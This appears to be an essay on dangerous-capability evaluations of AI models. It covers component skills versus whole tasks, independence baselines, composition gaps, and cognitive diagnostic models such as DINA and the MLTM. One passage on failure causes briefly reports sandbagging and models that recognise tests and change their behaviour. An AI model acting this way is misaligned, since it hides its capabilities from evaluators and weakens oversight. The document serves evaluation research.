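# Component Skills and Composition in Dangerous-Capability Evaluations

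## Component skills, composition and dangerous-capability tests

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would make severe harm easier to cause, such as mounting a cyberattack or helping to develop a weapon. AI developers run these tests during training and before release, and use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues distinguished these tests from alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model is inclined to use its capabilities for harm. They expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several dangerous capabilities.

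Hazardous tasks tend to be long, and evaluators often test them in pieces. Each piece is a component skill, an ability that a larger task needs and that an evaluator can test alone. Composition is choosing, ordering and connecting component skills to complete the larger task. If a model passes a test of every component skill but fails the larger task, what does it lack?

How reassuring a failed test is depends on why the model failed. If the model has the component skills but cannot combine them, it may need only someone to combine them for it. Shevlane and colleagues noted that a user, a hired worker or another AI system can sometimes supply a capability the model lacks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, adds that several moderate abilities may be enough for effective action once a suitable workflow combines them.

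Evaluators describe the stakes in terms of uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Post-training is the training that follows a model's initial training on text. It uses either worked examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2024) uses "post-training enhancement" more broadly, to include better prompts and tools. Post-training can change what a model does with skills it already has, which can make an earlier test result out of date.

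### Tests of parts and tests of wholes

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by an association of AI developers, sorts current practice into three kinds of assessment.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with models that developers have already assessed. If the new model scores consistently lower than one they judged safe to release, they infer that it is safe too. The assessment is mostly automated and takes days. Its benchmarks mainly test the component skills of scientific knowledge, reasoning and solving short technical problems. A few include whole tasks, such as fixing a reported fault in a real software project, but not the hazardous tasks themselves. The inference therefore depends on general ability being correlated with ability in the dangerous domain.

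A bottleneck assessment is designed to test component skills. Domain experts identify a capability whose absence now stops people from causing severe harm, such as practical laboratory skill, and evaluators test whether the model has it or can give it to a novice. A negative result supports a firmer conclusion than a positive one. If the capability is truly necessary, a model that cannot supply it does not enable the harm, however well it combines other skills. A model that supplies every capability on the list may or may not manage the whole task. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers may then add precautionary safeguards or run a more realistic test. A negative result can still mislead, because experts may pick the wrong bottleneck or an adversary may pair two models so that each covers what the other lacks.

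Threat simulation assessments come closest to testing a whole threat scenario, because they simulate substantial segments of one from end to end, with safe stand-ins for anything dangerous. Some measure uplift directly by comparing novices who have the model with a control group who have only ordinary resources. Others leave the model to work alone. Both are types of end-to-end evaluation, in which the model must carry out a whole task or a long part of it. They are expensive, and small samples can hide a real effect. Trials also supply a clear goal, a workplace and materials, which a malicious actor would have to arrange, so participants don't have to do all of the composition themselves.

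Developers often start with tests that need few resources and move to those that need more, though the Forum's report describes practice as more flexible than that. Some have also begun to break hard challenges into component skills, hoping that progress on these skills will give early warning of success on the full challenge. This depends on a stable relation between performance on the skills and performance on the challenge.

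### Why a model fails a whole task

A model may fail a task for reasons other than being unable to combine its skills. It may lack a skill, have the skill but use it unreliably, run out of its allotted time or tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), refuse the task, or not try.

A model can score perfectly on every component test and still lack a skill the full task requires, because the tests cover only the components somebody thought to list. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives a harmless example from software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, passed the project maintainers' own tests on 38% of the issues it attempted. METR then reviewed a subset of the submissions by hand and found none that a maintainer could have accepted unchanged. The core function was often right, but the submissions did not meet other project requirements that the tests did not measure.

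Unreliability can also cause a model to fail the full task. An evaluator may reasonably record a pass for a model that gets a step right nine times in ten, but the model will probably fail at least once in a task that repeats the step many times.

Composition failure, in the strict sense, means failing a whole task while reliably passing a test of every part. For example, a model might be able to look up trains, compare hotels and add up costs, and still book the hotel before checking that any train runs that day.

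Token limits can produce a result that looks very similar. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models solved around 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more, and that some tasks took up to 50 million. An evaluator who set a lower limit would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models. Long tasks are most prone to this error, because a limit that is ample for one step may be too low for twenty.

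Refusal and lack of effort are weak evidence about a model's capability. METR's 2024 guidelines list ethical refusals alongside "laziness", where a model does part of a task and suggests that someone else finish it. Models may also underperform deliberately, which evaluators call sandbagging. In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum thought that models did not yet do this on their own to a significant degree. In February 2026, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, an announcement of an international expert review, reported that some models could tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

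METR advised sorting failures by how easily someone could fix them. Refusals, software bugs and mistaken token limits count as "spurious", and the evaluator should fix them and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Faulty reasoning about a technical concept, or trouble using information from earlier in a long task, counts as a real limitation. Some failures fall between the two, such as when an agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. METR based these categories on experience and had not tested them experimentally, but evaluators should still remove spurious causes before diagnosing a composition failure.

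A failed run may give no information about the skill an evaluator cares about. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separates runs that fail before a skill is needed from runs that fail at the skill itself. For example, if a model never finds a piece of information, the run cannot show whether the model would have remembered it. The overall success rate does not distinguish the two cases.

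### The independence baseline

To judge whether a model does worse on a whole task than its success on the individual steps would predict, an evaluator needs a baseline. The usual one is the independence baseline, which is the product of the step success rates. This is the expected success rate on the whole task if the steps succeed independently of each other.

A harmless task might have two steps: reading the total from a photographed receipt in yen, then converting it to euros at a given exchange rate. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time when an evaluator tests that step alone, the baseline for the whole task is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If the model completes the whole task on only 40% of receipts, ordinary unreliability explains the drop from 100% to 81%, but not the remaining 41 percentage points.

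Small error rates compound quickly under this rule. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that if each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of getting every step right falls below one half at 69 steps. They call the product of the steps' success rates "only a baseline" because errors depend on one another and an agent can recover from them.

Dependence between steps can make the true success rate of a task higher or lower than the product of the step rates. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example of two steps that each succeed half the time, so the product of their rates is one quarter. If a single coin flip decides both steps, and heads means success on each, the whole task succeeds half the time. If heads means success on the first step and tails means success on the second, the task never succeeds.

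On the receipts, dependence between the steps can change the whole-task rate much less. Each step fails on 10% of them, so at least 10% and at most 20% fail overall, and the whole-task rate must be between 80% and 90%. A result of 40% is far below that range, so either the steps became less reliable once the model had to do them in sequence, or something went wrong in connecting them. Dependence is harder to rule out as the explanation in a longer task. Ten steps at 90% have a baseline of 35%, but dependence alone could put the true rate anywhere from zero to 90%.

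In the pilot study *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) had models work out the sales tax on synthetic invoices in five scored steps. Santos expects overall results to exceed the product of the step scores when errors cluster on the same hard cases, and to fall below it when errors scatter or arise in the handoff between steps. There is some evidence that errors cluster within a run. Wang and colleagues cite figures showing that code edits by GPT-4, now an old model, eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. They caution that harder tasks may account for part of the difference.

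Recovering from errors raises a model's success rate. In Santos's notation, if a step succeeds at rate *p* and a checking process catches and repairs its failures at rate *q*, the effective success rate is *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*. If checking repairs half the failures in the receipt example, each step rises from 90% to 95% and the baseline from 81% to about 90%. This helps only with errors that the check can detect; a wrong total in the right format goes uncorrected. Over long runs the effect can be large. In an illustrative model by Wang and colleagues, a run picks up an error with 3% probability at each step, and an uncorrected error becomes irreversible with 5% probability at each step after that. Raising the chance of recovery per step from zero to 25% increases the chance of completing 100 steps without an irreversible error from about 0.1 to about 0.6.

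*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested how well the milestone method predicts real results. Phuong and colleagues had proposed the method earlier that year for dangerous-capability tests. It divides a task into ordered stages, starts the model at each stage as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates. The study used ten harmless tasks, with 100 runs of each full task and 100 of each stage. When a run counted as a success only if it passed every stage in order, the estimates agreed well with the measured rates, and only one task's measured rate fell outside the estimate's confidence interval. When only the final answer counted, seven did, and the estimates were consistently too low because the models were reaching correct answers by routes that the list of stages did not include.

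An estimate built from parts can understate what a model will achieve, which is the more worrying error for a safety test. The good agreement under strict grading was also partly due to the design. Højmark and colleagues started each stage from states the model had reached in earlier runs, so they were multiplying the probability of each stage given success so far. For a fixed sequence, that product is exactly the probability of completing every stage. Phuong and colleagues had started from solutions written by people. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) points out that success from a prepared state need not match success from a state the model reaches unaided, and that the test does not check whether it does. A tidy starting point may make the model look more capable than it is, or it may make the model continue from work it would have done differently.

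Their analysis also shows that the product describes only one pass through the task, whereas a real user can try again. The chance of eventual success then depends on how much progress each failure destroys. In their example, a model attempts each of four stages ten times and fails every time. Under their assumptions, if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, this record supports the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the model has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the model keeps the stages it has passed, the record supports that claim for only 10 attempts.

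### The composition gap

The composition gap is the share of cases in which a model passes every part alone but fails the whole. Because it follows individual cases, it can differ from the shortfall from the baseline, which compares only overall rates. Suppose the model passes both steps alone on 81 of 100 receipts and also completes the whole task on 81, so there is no shortfall. If ten of those successes came on receipts where it had failed a step alone, it must have failed the whole task on ten receipts where it passed both steps, and the composition gap is 10%. Or suppose the errors on both steps fall on the same ten receipts, so the model passes both steps on 90. If it completes the whole task on 40 of those and no others, the gap is 50%, although the shortfall is still 41 points.

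The gap can be misleading when each part is tested only once, because a single pass may be luck. If the model's errors on receipts are pure chance, it will pass both parts alone 81% of the time and fail the whole in 19% of those cases. This gives a gap of about 15% even though the model has no trouble combining the parts. Testing each part repeatedly reduces this problem, so the definition of composition failure requires a model to pass the parts reliably.

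Measuring the gap also requires separate scores for parts and wholes. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, provides both. A model can pass some capability checks within a task it fails, and completing a task does not prove that it showed every capability the task was meant to require. *Imaging-101* (2026) similarly scores a coding agent's plan, individual program modules and final result on scientific imaging tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had both the plan and the modules right on seven tasks and completed five of them. The published percentages imply 57 tasks in total, so the composition gap is 2 of 57 tasks, or about 4%. Measured against only the tasks where every part was right, it is 2 of 7, or 29%. Studies differ in which denominator they use, and the choice can greatly change how large the gap looks. The percentages also imply that the model completed 17 tasks, 12 of them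 with a faulty plan or faulty modules. Seven tasks are too few to estimate a rate reliably, but in these results passing the parts was neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for passing the whole.

Counts like these require a part score and a whole score for every case, but most benchmarks record only whether each answer was right. A cognitive diagnostic model (CDM), a statistical model from educational testing, uses these right-or-wrong results and a table of the skills each question requires to infer which skills a test taker has. Because a CDM describes a test taker by a pattern of skills instead of a single score, it might, in principle, identify an AI model that has the component skills but cannot combine them.

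## What a cognitive diagnostic model can infer

Two students who each get 12 of 20 arithmetic questions right may need different help, one with fractions and the other with decimals. A CDM can tell such students apart, as Effatpanah, Kunina-Habenicht and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Large-Scale Mathematical Assessments*. It may also be able to tell an AI model that lacks a component skill from one that has the skills but cannot combine them, depending on how the CDM links skills to answers.

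### The Q-matrix and the skill profile

An analyst begins with a Q-matrix, a table with one row for each test item and one column for each skill, and enters 1 where an item requires a skill and 0 where it does not. Suppose a test covers two skills, reading a table and converting units. An item that shows a table of trail lengths and asks which trail is longest requires only reading, so its row is 1, 0. An item that asks for 5 miles in kilometres requires only converting, so its row is 0, 1. An item that shows a table of trail lengths in miles and asks for the longest trail's length in kilometres requires both skills, so its row is 1, 1.

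A skill profile has the same form, with 1 for each skill the test taker has and 0 for each skill they lack. Two skills allow four profiles: both, only reading, only converting, and neither. Each added skill doubles the number, so ten skills allow 1,024 profiles and twenty allow more than a million. In the standard models, a skill is either present or absent.

Statistical software uses the answers to estimate each test taker's profile, which cannot be observed directly. It also estimates the properties of each item and the share of test takers who have each profile.

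### The DINA model

One of the simplest CDMs is DINA ("deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate"). *Guessing and Cognitive Diagnostics* (Lutz, 2014) traces the model to Haertel in 1989 and takes its notation from a 2001 paper by Junker and Sijtsma. The calculation has two steps.

The deterministic step works like an "and" gate in electronics, which outputs 1 only if every input is 1. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, call the output the ideal response and write it as a product. For two skills it is

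η = α₁^(q₁) × α₂^(q₂)

where α₁ and α₂ are the test taker's entries in the skill profile and q₁ and q₂ are the item's entries in the Q-matrix. Anything to the power 0 counts as 1, so a skill that the item does not require drops out. A required skill keeps its own value, so a single missing skill makes the whole product 0.

The noisy step allows for accidents. Each item has a slip, *s*, which is the chance of failing it despite having every required skill. It also has a guess, *g*, which is the chance of passing it without them. The probability of a correct answer is therefore

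1 − *s* if η = 1, and *g* if η = 0.

A test taker who can read tables but not convert units has η = 1 on the reading items and η = 0 on all other items. With slip and guess probabilities of 0.1, that person passes a reading item 90% of the time and any other item 10% of the time. On an item that requires both skills, a test taker who lacks one has the same 10% chance of passing as a test taker who lacks both.

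Liu and colleagues chose DINA because multi-step mathematics questions often need several skills at once. That is a good reason to treat the skills as necessary, but DINA also treats them as sufficient, apart from slips. Its "and" gate has inputs for reading tables and converting units, but none for connecting the two. Lutz notes that test takers with the same profile always have the same ideal response. So if two people have both skills, DINA gives them the same chance of answering each item correctly, even if one always converts the wrong row.

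### A test taker who fits no profile

Suppose the test has ten reading items, ten converting items and ten joint items, which need both skills. Every item has a slip probability and a guess probability of 0.1. A test taker gets 9 reading items, 9 converting items and 1 joint item right. The independence baseline is about eight joint items right, so anyone looking at these scores would suspect a composition failure.

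DINA offers four profiles to choose from:

| Skill profile | Reading items expected right | Converting items expected right | Joint items expected right | Likelihood of the observed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.9¹⁹ × 0.1¹¹ |
| Only reading | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9¹⁹ × 0.1¹¹ |
| Only converting | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.9¹⁹ × 0.1¹¹ |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9¹¹ × 0.1¹⁹ |

The likelihood of a profile is the probability that someone with that profile would give exactly these right and wrong answers. Because slip and guess are both 0.1, each answer that matches the profile's ideal response multiplies the likelihood by 0.9, and each mismatch multiplies it by 0.1. Under "both", 9 reading answers, 9 converting answers and 1 joint answer match, for a total of 19, and the other 11 do not. Under "only reading", 9 reading answers, 1 converting answer and 9 joint answers match, which is also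 19. "Only converting" gives the same count by symmetry.

So three profiles have the same likelihood, about 1.4 in a trillion, and each is badly wrong about one set of ten items. DINA with these two skills has no profile that predicts scores of 9, 9 and 1. Such a profile would match 27 of the 30 answers, and its likelihood would be 9⁸ (about 43 million) times higher.

Software will still report a probability for each profile. If the four profiles are equally common among test takers, each of the three tied profiles gets a probability of one third, and "neither" gets a probability close to zero. Two of the three include reading, so the reported chance that this person, who answered 9 of 10 questions correctly, can read a table is two thirds. These probabilities depend on who else took the test. If "both" is three times as common as each of the other profiles, its probability rises to three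 fifths.

### How the failure becomes a property of the items

The example so far fixes slip and guess in advance. In practice, analysts estimate them from everyone's answers, which can make the misfit disappear.

Suppose that almost nobody in the group can combine the two skills. People who can read tables and convert units keep failing the joint items, and the software may account for this by raising the slip on those items to 0.9. A test taker with both skills then passes a joint item only 10% of the time. Scores of 9, 9 and 1 are now the expected scores for the profile "both", and its likelihood becomes 0.9²⁷ × 0.1³. The likelihood of each single-skill profile stays at 0.9¹⁹ × 0.1¹¹. The likelihood of "both" is therefore 9⁸, or about 43 million, times that of either single-skill profile.

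This profile correctly shows that the test taker has both skills, but it doesn't record the failure to combine them. That failure is instead included in the slip of the ten joint items, which makes those items look hard. The joint items also no longer affect the diagnosis, because every profile now gives a 10% chance of passing them. A second test taker who scored 9, 9 and 9 and has no trouble combining the skills would get the same profile.

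Suppose half of the people with both skills get nine of ten joint items right and the other half get one. If the analyst classes all of them as having both skills, their average success on the joint items is 50%, so the best-fitting slip is 0.5. Each person is then equally likely to get a joint item right or wrong, which makes a score of 9 out of 10 exactly as likely as 1 out of 10, and under the DINA model the whole difference between the two halves is due to chance.

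The slip parameter covers anything that makes people fail an item when the Q-matrix implies that they should pass, including the rules of the test, so a slip need not be a careless mistake. Junker and Sijtsma warned, as Lutz reports, that the parameter need not represent a real slip, or the guess parameter a real guess. In *Leveraging Psychometric Modeling for Enhancing Programming Skill Assessments*, Li, Zhang and colleagues fitted DINA to about 180 students' work on 21 programming exercises. They scored the same work under four rules. The strictest counted only code that passed every check on the first run. Two intermediate rules allowed five runs, one of them with a five-minute limit, and the most lenient allowed unlimited time and attempts.

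Estimated slips fell substantially under the most lenient rule. One exercise looked very difficult at first, but students solved it with enough attempts. Engineering students had the lowest average skill estimates for loops and branching when only the first attempt counted, and the highest when attempts were unlimited. The groups were small, so the ranking may not be reliable, but the same students and exercises produced different slip and skill estimates depending on how many attempts counted. An AI evaluator who changes a token limit or the number of attempts should expect these estimates to change too.

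### Interaction terms in G-DINA

DINA is deliberately rigid, and more general models relax it. In 2011 de la Torre published the generalized DINA model, or G-DINA, which allows a test taker with some of the required skills to do better than one with none. Effatpanah and colleagues give its formula for an item *j* that requires two skills:

P(correct) = δ_j0 + δ_j1 α₁ + δ_j2 α₂ + δ_j12 α₁α₂

The intercept δ_j0 is the chance of passing with neither skill. The main effects δ_j1 and δ_j2 are what each skill adds to that chance when it is the only one present. The interaction δ_j12 is what having both skills adds beyond the sum of the main effects. It applies only when both skills are present, because α₁α₂ is 0 otherwise.

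Suppose people with neither skill pass a certain joint item 10% of the time, people who can only read tables 20%, people who can only convert units 15%, and people with both skills 90%. The intercept is then 0.10, the main effects are 0.10 for reading tables and 0.05 for converting units, and the interaction is the remaining 0.65. DINA is the special case in which both main effects are zero. For the joint items in the worked example, its intercept is 0.1 and its interaction is 0.8.

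The interaction measures the benefit of having the skills together, but its subscript is *j*, for the item, so it has the same value for everyone who attempts that item. When slip on the joint items rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the interaction falls from 0.8 to zero. An analyst could infer from this that having both skills no longer helps on those items, but not which test takers can combine the skills, because the model applies the full interaction to everyone with the profile "both".

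Adding flexibility of this kind doesn't help, because the full G-DINA model already gives each combination of required skills its own success rate on each item. For a given Q-matrix, only the profiles can still be adjusted. Effatpanah and colleagues note that the other general CDMs fit data identically in their full forms.

Interactions between skills do not always improve a diagnosis. Effatpanah and colleagues compared several CDMs on the answers of 5,336 third-grade pupils to a mathematics test in Luxembourg. They preferred a version of the additive CDM, in which each skill raises the chance of success by a fixed amount, without interactions. It gave more interpretable results than G-DINA, and adding up the skills described those pupils' answers to that test well enough. This result describes how success on the items depends on a pupil's skill profile, but it does not show whether some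 pupils with all the skills were failing to use them together.

### Why single-skill items matter

We could tell that something was wrong in the worked example because each skill was also tested alone. Without the ten converting items, the same test taker would have scores of 9 for reading and 1 for the joint items. With slip and guess back at 0.1, "only reading" predicts exactly those scores and fits them better than "both" by the same factor of 43 million. DINA would wrongly give near certainty that the test taker cannot convert units, because a composition failure would produce the same scores as a missing skill.

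The shorter test also cannot distinguish someone who can only convert units from someone with neither skill, however many answers they give, because both have a 10% chance on every item. *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability* (2017) calls a Q-matrix complete if every profile produces a different distribution of answers. For DINA, this means that each skill must have at least one item that requires only that skill. Completeness is necessary for identifiability, and so is having each skill appear in at least three items. A model is identifiable if only one set of values for the slips, guesses and profile shares could have produced the observed distribution of answers. If more than one set could have, testing more people does not show which is correct.

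The requirements are stricter if the analyst wants to learn the Q-matrix itself from the answers. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) proves conditions under which this is possible with DINA, again including completeness. For K skills, these conditions require at least K + ⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1 items, so two skills need at least 4 items and twenty need at least 26. These are minimums for identifiability in principle, and accurate estimates may take many more items.

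Adding combining as a third skill, required only by the joint items, lets the model represent the failure in the worked example. The profile "reading and converting, but not combining" then predicts scores of 9, 9 and 1. This requires another column in the Q-matrix but no new statistical model. However, the Q-matrix is incomplete because no item can test combining without also testing the skills being combined. A person who cannot read tables will fail the joint items whether or not they can combine, so their answers provide no evidence about that skill. The eight possible profiles therefore form only five distinguishable groups. The composition failure is one of them, but the share of all test takers who have the combining skill cannot be estimated.

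Published hierarchical CDMs remove some ambiguities of this sort by assumption. Effatpanah and colleagues describe models in which one skill is a prerequisite for another, which rules out any profile that has the later skill without the earlier one. If four skills form a single chain, the number of possible profiles falls from 16 to 5. An analyst who declared reading and converting to be prerequisites for combining would exclude the three indistinguishable cases without any evidence from the answers.

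A bigger problem is that the column's label may be wrong. A third column for the joint items covers anything those items require beyond reading and converting. The joint items might be longer, or they might ask for an answer to one decimal place when the test taker never rounds, and the scores would still be 9, 9 and 1. The column would then be labelled "combining" but measure a missing component skill. Only the design of the items can rule this out, for example by testing rounding alone or by keeping the answer format the same throughout.

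### When the Q-matrix is wrong or comes too late

Effatpanah and colleagues describe two basic errors in a Q-matrix: leaving out a skill that an item requires and listing one that it does not need. Either can distort the slip and guess estimates and give test takers the wrong profiles. Lutz adds that poor fit or extreme slips and guesses may indicate a faulty Q-matrix. A slip of 0.9 on the joint items could therefore mean that people who have both skills fail to combine them, or that the items require a third skill missing from the Q-matrix.

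Fit statistics can't always show which Q-matrix is right. If nobody in the group knows how to round, a Q-matrix that includes rounding and one that leaves it out can fit the answers equally well. The first explains the failures by a skill that everyone lacks, and the second explains them by a high slip.

These problems are worse when an analyst fits a CDM to a test that was not designed for diagnosis, which is called retrofitting. The analyst has to decide after the fact which skills each item requires, usually without enough single-skill items. Effatpanah and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, report that retrofitting loses information, describes the skills less accurately and makes it doubtful whether the resulting groups of test takers are real. The designers of their Luxembourg test instead chose the skills first, from the curriculum and from theories of how children do mathematics,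 and then wrote items to match. Lutz also recommends this order, arguing that a CDM is a way of testing a theory about the items, so the theory has to come first.

Building a Q-matrix for a large set of questions is slow. In *Curriculum Brain*, Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj (2026) argue that schools hardly use CDMs more because of this work than because of any weakness in the CDMs themselves. Language models can now draft Q-matrices, with mixed results. In one study that Tamboli and colleagues cite, researchers compared Q-matrices that several AI models wrote for a 20-item reading test with a version that experts had validated. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The best AI model scored 0.63, higher than all four human raters. The other AI models did worse than the humans, and newer versions scored lower when the researchers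 repeated the test a year later.

Using an AI to write the Q-matrix saves labour but doesn't supply missing items. If no question tests unit conversion alone, the Q-matrix will be incomplete even if it describes every question perfectly.

### Models that give combining its own parameter

A model from another branch of psychometrics does have a parameter for the combining step. Susan Embretson, then publishing as Susan Whitely, introduced this multicomponent latent trait model (MLTM) in 1980. It gives a test taker a level of ability on each component skill, whereas DINA assigns only a 1 or a 0.

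Embretson and Yang (2006), in *Multicomponent Latent Trait Models for Complex Tasks*, explain the reasoning behind it. In many statistical models with several abilities, a high level of one makes up for a low level of another. That doesn't suit a task with stages, where each stage needs correct information from the one before. Being excellent at converting units is no help to someone who has read the wrong number from the table. The MLTM therefore multiplies:

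P(whole) = P₁ × P₂ × …

Each factor is the chance of success on one component, given that the preceding component came out right. The factor depends on the gap between the test taker's ability on that component, θ, and the item's difficulty on it, β:

P = exp(θ − β) / (1 + exp(θ − β))

If a test taker's ability equals a component's difficulty, the chance of success on that component is 50%. If ability is 2.2 units higher, the chance is 90%. A test taker with that margin on both components has an 81% chance on the whole item, the same as the independence baseline for reading and converting a receipt. In its basic form, the MLTM is the independence baseline plus a way to estimate the step rates from abilities and difficulties. Like the baseline, it has no term for combining the steps.

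That term enters when test takers attempt both the parts and the whole of the same item. Embretson's 1984 formulation then adds two parameters. The first, *a*, is the probability of passing the whole item when the test taker has passed every component. The second, *g*, is the probability of passing the whole after failing at least one component. For two components, the overall success rate becomes

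P(whole) = *a* × P₁P₂ + *g* × (1 − P₁P₂)

Setting *a* to 1 and *g* to 0 gives the simple product. On the receipts, each step succeeded 90% of the time, but the whole task succeeded only 40% of the time. If the model never completed a receipt after failing a step, *a* would be about 0.49.

The composition gap, which is the chance of passing both components but failing the whole, is (1 − *a*) × P₁P₂. Among only the cases where every part was right, the gap is 1 − *a*. This conditional gap was 29% for the coding agent in *Imaging-101*, so *a* would be about 0.71.

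Estimating *a* takes a specially designed study. In Embretson's early work, people first solved ordinary multiple-choice verbal analogies. Some time later, they attempted two partial tasks made from the same items. In one, they saw the analogy without the answer options and had to state its rule. In the other, they received a correct rule and had to pick the answer that followed from it. Supplying the rule isolates the second component, but it also gives people a clean starting point. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* raises the same problem about testing AI agents from prepared states.

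A weaker design tests parts and wholes on different items. Embretson and Yang report that researchers used this design for synonym questions, which they divided into thinking of a possible synonym and judging whether it fits. The two-component model fitted well, and thinking of a synonym mattered far more to success. But *a* is a count of results on the whole item after the same person passes its parts, so without matched results the analysis goes back to the plain product.

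Embretson and Yang also tested a method that estimates component abilities from whole-item answers alone. In simulated data, its estimates had a correlation of about 0.82 with the true abilities, compared with about 0.91 when the simulated test takers also attempted the parts. This is a respectable result, but it applies to data in which the probability of solving the whole item is the product of the probabilities of solving its parts. If people failed at combining the parts, the model could represent that failure only as lower ability or higher difficulty on some component.

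The 1984 model has a parameter, *a*, that closely matches composition, but there are two reasons not to take it as a measure of whether a particular test taker can compose. The first is that *a* has a single value for the whole test, which Embretson and Yang estimate by counting response patterns over all persons and items together. The MLTM lets abilities vary from person to person, but not the success of the combining step.

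The second is that *a*, like the composition gap, can mislead when people attempt each component only once. A simulation that Embretson and Yang ran for another purpose shows this. They simulated 2,000 people answering 15 items, each with two components. They drew the result on each component at random, then drew the result on the whole item separately, with a success probability equal to the product of the component probabilities. Combining the components therefore added no difficulty, and the simulated people passed the whole item about as often as they passed both components, around 45% of the time. Yet the estimate of *a* was 0.64, meaning that they failed the whole item in 36% of the cases where they had passed both components.

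Embretson's later models developed in other directions. The general component latent trait model, also from 1984, predicts how difficult each component of an item will be from features of the item. In a reading-comprehension question, for instance, the difficulty of understanding the text depends on its vocabulary and syntax, and the difficulty of choosing an answer depends on how much inference the question demands. In 2013 Embretson and Yang published a version for diagnosis, the MLTM-D, for broad tests in which different items involve different components. Lutz gives its formula as

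P(whole) = P₁^(c₁) × P₂^(c₂) × …

where *c* is 1 if the item involves a component and 0 if it doesn't, much as in a Q-matrix. The component probabilities depend in turn on finer skills within each component. There is no counterpart to *a*. A test taker who succeeds on every component succeeds on the item.

Lutz extended the MLTM-D to allow for guessing by giving each item a minimum chance of success that does not depend on the components. In simulations with guessing, the extended model estimated item properties more accurately than the original. The extension accounts for people who pass an item without the skills, but it has no term for people who have the skills and fail. Researchers still use this family of models. For example, *Delving into the Complexity of Analogical Reasoning* applies a generalized MLTM-D to puzzles made of figures, to study how the figures' visual features and rules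 such as rotation affect difficulty.

The MLTM does come with a check that applies to individual test takers. Embretson's 1984 paper recommends comparing actual success on whole items with the success predicted from the component estimates, both item by item and person by person. Someone whose whole-item results fall far below the prediction may be failing at composition, like the test taker with scores of 9, 9 and 1. However, the person-by-person comparison that Embretson and Yang describe is a correlation, which stays high if everyone falls short by the same proportion. To detect a weakness that all the test takers share, an analyst has to compare the predicted and actual success rates directly.

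## Diagnostic models fitted to language models

*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, lists CDMs among the theories of capability that evaluators could borrow from psychometrics, but cautions that evaluators will have to adapt these theories because psychologists developed them to describe people. Public leaderboards often record every answer, so they already contain the right-or-wrong tables that a CDM needs, sometimes for thousands of models. Since 2025, several research groups have fitted diagnostic models to tables like these. None of the groups set out to find composition failure, but their study designs determine whether they could have detected it.

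### SkillEval

The largest of these studies, *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), analysed about 36 million answers from 3,811 language models to 9,523 questions. The questions came from five public benchmarks covering competition mathematics (MATH), mixed reasoning puzzles (BBH), graduate-level science (GPQA), reasoning about stories (MuSR) and following precise instructions (IFEval).

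GPT-4o-mini listed the skills each question required, 2.9 on average. Its lists contained 13,276 different skill descriptions, which a clustering program merged into 100 skills. Three people with master's degrees in engineering checked a sample of 780 skill-question pairs, and a majority accepted 83.6% of them. They judged whether the question needed the listed skill, but not whether it also needed skills that weren't listed. Omitted skills matter more than wrongly listed ones for detecting composition failure, because a model that lacks an unlisted skill can appear to have failed to combine the listed ones.

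Arda and colleagues used a neural CDM, which predicts the chance that language model *i* answers question *j* correctly as

P(correct) = σ( f( α_j (θ_i − d_j) ⊙ q_j ) )

θ_i lists the language model's ability on each of the 100 skills, from 0 to 1, and d_j lists the question's difficulty on each. The calculation subtracts difficulty from ability, then multiplies the difference by α_j, which measures how sharply the question separates strong from weak test takers, and by q_j, the question's row of the Q-matrix, so that skills the question doesn't require have no effect. A small neural network, f, combines the resulting values, and σ turns its output into a predicted probability of success. The network's weights cannot be negative, so more ability never lowers that probability.

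SkillEval's profiles are stable across training runs. When Arda and colleagues trained it five times from different random starting points, its estimates for each skill had an average correlation of 0.96 between runs. For IRTNet, which describes each language model with hundreds of unnamed numbers, the correlations were about zero, and no higher than 0.43 even after the best possible rotation of one run to match another. SkillEval is more stable because its fixed Q-matrix ties each number to a named skill, but any mistake in that matrix also recurs in every run.

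Using named skills weakens prediction on unseen questions. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. On unseen questions, SkillEval scored 0.72 and IRTNet 0.75. On questions that had appeared in training, both scored about 0.82, while a simple model from item response theory (IRT), which gives each language model a single overall ability, scored 0.86. The simple model learns a separate difficulty for every question, which explains both its higher score and why it can't make predictions for unseen questions.

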